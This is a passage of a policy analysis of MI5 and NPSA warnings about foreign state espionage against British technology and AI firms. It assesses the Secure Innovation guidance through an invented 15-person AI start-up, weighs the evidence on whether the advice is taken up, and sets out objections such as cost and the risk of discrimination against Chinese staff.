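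From 2024 the figures also include a great deal of violence. techUK's summary of that year's speech lists technology as a target of state threats, alongside government information, democracy, journalists and human rights defenders. In 2025 McCallum said the 35% rise covered espionage, "including against our Parliament, our universities, our critical infrastructure". He did not include companies in that list. He then described state actors commissioning surveillance, sabotage, arson and physical attacks.

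Iran's share must have grown quickly. According to techUK's summary, MI5 and the police responded to 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots between 2022 and October 2024. A year later, McCallum reported more than 20 in the previous twelve months. By October 2026, according to CNN, police had arrested more than 50 people over Iran-linked plots, most of them aimed at British Jewish communities. An investigation into a planned stabbing and one into a stolen AI model would each add one to the total, so an AI company can't read the 48% or the 35% as a rise in its own risk.

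### What MI5 leaves out

None of these official figures isolates AI companies. The closest is the count of more than 100 academics in the September 2026 alert, but it mixes AI with other subjects and does not cover firms. None of the figures measures successful thefts or the value of British companies' losses. In July 2022 McCallum said China's acquisition of technology had "been described as 'the biggest wealth transfer in human history'", but he did not say who described it that way or give an amount.

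Some of these gaps would be hard for anyone to fill. A company may never notice that a spy has copied its files, because it still has them. The damage depends on what a competitor does with the files years later, and on whether that competitor would have caught up anyway. Counting the AI companies among known targets should be easier, since MI5 presumably knows who employs the people it warns.

When critics complain that nobody can check its numbers, MI5 answers that it has good reason to work in secret. In his November 2022 update, McCallum said that MI5 would always keep its methods confidential because "we must protect our agents, our people and our operations". This argument is persuasive for some of the missing numbers. If MI5 announced that it had, say, 60 open investigations into Chinese technology theft, China's Ministry of State Security could compare that with its own number of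 operations and estimate how many had gone unnoticed. Publishing the details of a foiled investment could expose the person who reported it.

The FBI has nonetheless been more forthcoming. At Stanford, Christopher Wray told reporters that the bureau had more than 2,000 current investigations linked to China. The Record also reports that in 2020 William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said more than 1,000 FBI cases concerned theft of intellectual property associated with China. American agents and informants need protection too, but the FBI is much larger than MI5 and is also a police force that takes cases to court, so a total may reveal less about it than the equivalent would about MI5.

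Secrecy is a weaker reason for MI5 to be vague about figures it has already chosen to publish. McCallum has announced 20,000 approaches, and it is difficult to see what a foreign service would gain from also learning what year the count began or whether the earlier 10,000 included Russia. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question MI5 in private, as McCallum pointed out in 2021, but the companies he is trying to persuade cannot, so they have to take the numbers on trust. In October 2025 he acknowledged that the courts had justly criticised MI5 during the previous year, and accepted that the service has "an additional duty" to meet the highest standards in what it tells judges because it works out of public view.

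## How the warnings are used to justify the NPSA's advice

McCallum wants companies to act on these warnings as well as believe them. In July 2022 he explained why the job of protecting British technology falls mostly to the people who own it. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies and universities hold most of what the Chinese Communist Party wants to take.
2. Much of the damage is preventable.
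3. MI5 can't grow enough to guard everything, and in a democracy it shouldn't.
4. So companies and universities must protect themselves, with official advice.

Public knowledge supports the claim that companies and universities hold most of the technology. This is close to obvious in AI, because private developers train most of the leading models and keep the weights. But McCallum said "by volume", which leaves open whether the most damaging losses would also come from private organisations.

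The claim about prevention has less support. In the text MI5 published, McCallum made it in one short sentence and didn't estimate how much damage he meant. Some of his cases make it plausible. The aviation expert might have turned down the second trip to China if he had been taught how to spot a fake recruiter, and Smith's Harlow could have withheld its best material until the buyer had paid for the whole company. But a small firm has much less chance against a well-resourced hacking group, and the public evidence doesn't show which kind of case is more common.

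MI5's limits are partly financial. The service has already cut back counter-terrorism work to make room for state threats, which suggests that it is stretched, though McCallum gave no figure for what full protection would cost. He also said that expanding the agencies to take on all this activity would be "wildly disproportionate" in a country that values its freedoms. Checking every start-up's staff and investors would intrude on many innocent people. Whether that would be disproportionate is a value judgement that evidence about Chinese spying cannot settle.

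Even if all this is right, the conclusion follows only if the advice works and companies take it. McCallum also did not mention that Parliament could make AI companies meet security standards, which would not require an enormous MI5 or every founder's goodwill.

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, gives a reason to expect the advice to work. Its *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* says that foreign states weigh risk against benefit when they choose a target, so they are less likely to try a company where they might be caught. This is plausible for one company, but the advice may do less to protect the country as a whole, because a spy who gives up on a well-protected start-up may move on to its competitor.

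### Warning and advice, 2021 to 2026

CPNI and the NCSC launched the main guidance, Secure Innovation, in May 2021, more than a year before McCallum and Wray spoke at Thames House. It gives security advice to technology start-ups, and the speeches brought it a bigger audience.

McCallum used the July 2022 speech to advertise CPNI's advice. Its campaign material was available at the event, and he ended with questions for every organisation, including whether it knew which "crown jewels" would compromise its future if someone stole them. He said CPNI wanted to reach ten times more organisations and would probably need a new name. The old name referred to national infrastructure, so software founders were unlikely to think it applied to them. In his November speech, also published by MI5, McCallum promised the change for the first half of 2023, and the NPSA replaced CPNI in March 2023. He didn't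 say how many organisations CPNI was reaching in 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether the NPSA has met the target.

NPSA's *The Threat*, which is aimed at investors, begins "Your next investment could make billions. For someone else." It describes the activities of certain states as a "terminal risk" to the businesses they target, then refers readers to the Secure Innovation guidance. Its example is the dispute over Chinese high-speed trains, in which the foreign partners included Siemens and Kawasaki. Losing a train design would hardly put companies of that size out of business, so the example gives little support to the claim of a "terminal risk".

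In a statement at Stanford in October 2023, McCallum presented both the warning and the remedy, a set of five principles shared by the Five Eyes services. He gave the figure of 20,000 approaches at the same event. The NPSA promoted its British guidance with a Quick Start Guide for founders.

The other four countries adopted their own editions of the full guidance a year later, on 28 October 2024. In NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*, McCallum named China as one of the states "working hard to steal the intellectual property" of start-ups. The British government began to subsidise security reviews for small technology firms in July 2025. The current round of applications opened on 23 October 2026, ten days after a threat update in which McCallum spoke of AI mainly as a danger.

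### The five principles in an invented case

Suppose a company of 15 people trains an AI model that finds faults in chip designs. In the same week, a recruiter on LinkedIn offers one of its engineers well-paid consulting work, and an obscure investment fund offers the founders £4 million. Its website doesn't list the fund's owners.

The first principle is "Know the Threats". NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* (2023) describes three kinds of adversary: states, competitors and criminals. The founders would ask who might want their model, such as a state building up its own chip industry or a rival firm. The recruiter could be working for either, or could be a fraudster or an ordinary headhunter, and the first message would look much the same in each case.

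"Secure your Environment" covers most of the everyday security work. Someone on the board takes responsibility for security. The founders list the assets the company could not survive losing, which here would probably be the model weights, the training code and the customers' unreleased chip designs. They give access only to people who need it, turn on multi-factor authentication and keep backups away from the main system. The NPSA and NCSC accept that a small company can't protect everything against every threat, so the company uses the list to decide where to focus its effort.

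If the founders have done this, the engineer knows whom to tell about the recruiter. *Think before you link*, NPSA's campaign about suspicious online profiles, sets out four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to the security manager, and remove the contact. Reporting is the awkward step, because the engineer has to tell her employer that somebody has offered her work. NPSA and NCSC advise companies to make reporting routine and free of blame. That should help, but someone who is already thinking of leaving may well keep quiet.

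"Secure your Products" has less to do with either message. It means designing products without security holes and deciding how to protect intellectual property. The founders need to make that decision before they talk to the fund, or they won't know what they can safely show it.

The offer of money falls under "Secure your Partnerships". NPSA and NCSC's *Background Checks Guidance* recommends tracing the fund's ownership to the "ultimate beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The founders would search company registers, sanctions lists, court records and old versions of the fund's website. Warning signs include a large shareholder from a state known to target British technology, a technical facility in such a state where the fund could copy the company's work, and any answer that doesn't match the records.

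The guidance has no rule for a fund whose ownership traces back to a holding company with secret owners. The NPSA and NCSC leave the judgement to the AI company and accept no liability for the result. A cautious founder would ask the fund to name its owners and turn down the investment if it refused. Until she had an answer, she would demonstrate the model without handing over the weights or code, and any contract would limit what the fund could see. AI is also one of the sensitive areas listed under the National Security and Investment Act, so she would check whether the deal had to go to the government for review.

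The *Secure Innovation* booklet also uses the Smith's Harlow case, and adds a commercial reason for caution that McCallum left out. The company lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the foreign investor, and this left it facing administration. It might have failed even if the buyer had never copied anything.

"Secure your Growth" applies once a company has taken investment and begun hiring. The NPSA and NCSC recommend background checks that match the sensitivity of each job, rules for foreign travel, attention to export controls, and an incident plan that assumes a security breach will eventually happen. They also recommend watching for unusual behaviour by staff. If the hypothetical engineer had said yes to the recruiter, a strange pattern of downloads might be the founders' last chance to notice. The NPSA and NCSC give the example of an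 employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly discussed jobs with Chinese officials for two years, then copied his employer's intellectual property to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China.

### Is any of this written for AI companies?

Very little in these principles is specific to AI, and founders have to work out for themselves that they most need to protect their model weights. In July 2026 the NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page offered general guidance for companies and for investors, with no separate edition for AI developers. The NPSA may advise the larger laboratories privately.

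General advice about access suits model weights reasonably well, since they are files a company can secure. It is less useful against a rival who buys ordinary access to a model and trains a copy on its answers, because the rival doesn't need to break in or recruit anyone.

The government's headline AI security measures of 12 October 2026 address harm that AI might do, rather than the theft of AI by foreign spies. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out four: using AI to strengthen cyber defences, considering stronger legal protections such as the reporting of serious AI incidents, preparing for incidents that involve autonomous agents, and testing the latest models. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute were among the bodies that issued the announcement, but the NPSA was not.

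The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the measures the same day as a way of protecting the public. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) also pointed out that developers openly release increasingly capable models. A foreign state can download those without spying, so the NPSA's advice on theft matters most to companies that keep their models private.

### What the evidence of use shows

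The most direct benefit MI5 has reported came from the Think Before You Link app, which CPNI launched on 17 May 2022 to help people check suspicious profiles. On 6 July, McCallum said that reports from users had generated more than 100 new intelligence leads. That is about two a day. A lead may come to nothing, and he didn't say how many pointed to real spies or how many of the users worked in technology.

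Many professionals knew little about who was behind fake profiles. The University of Portsmouth survey that the UK government published with the app found that 53% of the professionals questioned couldn't name a state that posts them. When asked why people create such profiles, 80% cited fraud and 64% cited economic espionage. Repeating the survey would show whether the campaign had changed these results.

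The NCSC announced in October 2024 that more than 500 companies had created a Secure Innovation "action plan". According to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*, a free tool generates the plan after a company answers 25 simple questions, which takes roughly five to ten minutes. At ten minutes each, 500 plans would take about 83 hours in total. If 10,000 British companies are at risk, the lower of the two numbers reported from McCallum's 2023 interview, about 5% of them had created a plan. The NCSC didn't say how many of the companies with plans were AI companies, or how many had done what their plan recommended.

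The security reviews are much more thorough. An approved reviewer visits the company, writes a report and checks on progress six months later. AI firms are eligible, and each company pays £500 of the £3,000 cost. Innovate UK plans to support up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. It doesn't treat the review as a certificate, because nobody audits whether companies carry out the recommendations.

The UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, the July 2025 press release that launched the scheme, reports that 98% of participants in a 2023 pilot said they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and that the same share promised to do more about security. But in the same release, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, says that 98% of businesses report lacking that knowledge. It seems more likely that someone reversed the pilot result than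 that the two figures describe different groups. The release's NPSA figures are better evidence that companies need help. They show that 39% of companies had only one protective measure in place and 55% did no checks before hiring.

Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* adds that participants felt they understood a wider range of risks after their reviews. However, they were likely to be grateful for £2,500 of free advice, and their feeling better informed does not show that the reviews prevent theft.

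None of this shows that foreign states are stealing less, which would be hard to show even with good data. Suppose one start-up in 200 loses technology to a foreign state each year. Among 1,000 reviewed companies, that would be five thefts, or two or three if the reviews prevented half of them. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and some victims would never notice the theft. The NPSA could more easily test behaviour. For instance, it could send harmless fake recruiter messages to staff at companies that had agreed to it, before and after training, and count how many people reported them.

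### Awareness and incentives in AI research

The best public study of how people in British AI respond to security advice is *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, which is about universities. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security led the study with academics from Cardiff University and published it in April 2025. It found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that researchers had little incentive to follow the government's guidance, according to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025).

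Academics build careers by publishing, and security measures may mean publishing less or later. Checking a foreign partner takes time, and the study found that academics had to do it without a clear view of current threats. They also struggled to predict how someone might later misuse their work. A researcher who turns down a collaboration loses out immediately, while any benefit goes mostly to the country and may never be visible.

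The study made 13 recommendations. It called for the government to give regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk, and for funders to make NPSA-accredited training for new staff and research students a condition of grants. Woollacott's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* quotes the study's view that academics must come to see security as "essential to high-quality research". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports that the study also covered the sensitive datasets used to train models, which could reveal something about defence planning.

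NCSC's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* describes two separate programmes, Trusted Research for universities and Secure Innovation for start-ups. The UK government also helps universities through its Research Collaboration Advice Team, whose advisers have dealt with more than 155 research institutions since March 2022. The team has 19 staff, 13 of them regional advisers, or about one regional adviser for every 12 institutions.

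WiredGov's December 2025 commentary, *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, argues that academics ignore the warnings because the government offers no "powerful, immediate examples", and that anonymous case studies won't change this. The same complaint applies to most of what McCallum has told companies. MI5's September 2026 alert, which named a Chinese institute and listed AI among its interests, came much closer to what the commentary asked for.

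Companies should have a stronger incentive than academics to protect their work, because a start-up's technology may be all it owns. But a founder with four months' money left has to focus on closing the next investment before worrying about what a foreign competitor might do in three years. The study can't show how founders weigh these concerns.

### Objections to the advice

The NPSA's advice has become harder for companies to ignore because funders have begun to attach it to their money. ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, includes the NPSA's action plan in its security guidance, along with getting a basic cyber security certificate within six months. It also strongly advises background checks on investors, suppliers and partners. A company that raises only private money doesn't face this pressure unless its investors share the concern.

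Compulsory standards would close that gap, but RAND, an American research organisation, warned in a study of AI security in the US that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. The government could avoid much of this by regulating only the developers of the most capable models and continuing to advise the 15-person company.

The advice is voluntary, but following it can be a burden. The £3,000 for a security review doesn't cover any of the improvements the reviewer recommends. The background checks could also take a lot of time. The NPSA and NCSC say at one point that companies should check partners who may have access to sensitive information, and at another that they should check all potential investors, suppliers and partners. For a small firm with 40 suppliers, the narrower check could take an afternoon and the broader one several weeks. The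 NPSA and NCSC argue that security costs less when a company builds it in from the start, and that it attracts investors and customers. This is reasonable for cheap measures such as multi-factor authentication, but they give no figures to show that the whole package pays for itself.

A more serious worry is that the warnings will make employers suspicious of Chinese researchers. McCallum anticipated this in 2022. He distinguished the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people and said that having almost 150,000 Chinese students in Britain was in almost all cases good for both sides. He added that he trusted his audience to "see the irony" if an authoritarian party accused him of Sinophobia.

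That is a better answer to Beijing than to a Chinese engineer looking for a job in Cambridge. The NPSA and NCSC include nationality and immigration status among the checks an employer could make, and a nervous founder might decide it is safest not to hire anyone Chinese. This would be unlawful discrimination and poor security. In McCallum's most detailed example of a fake job, the target was a British aviation expert, whom a nationality check would have missed. The booklet does give employers a fairer method, deciding how sensitive each job is and applying the same screening to everyone who does it. The NPSA could reduce the risk by warning employers directly against using nationality as a shortcut.

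The advice may also work against trade policy, since Britain wants foreign investment and many start-ups badly need it. McCallum answered that the country should be "both connected and resilient", making deliberate choices case by case. Ministers can make those choices for the large deals that reach them for review, but the founders of the invented start-up have to decide for themselves. If the unknown fund's £4 million is their only offer, following the advice could mean closing the company, even though the fund may have no involvement in spying.
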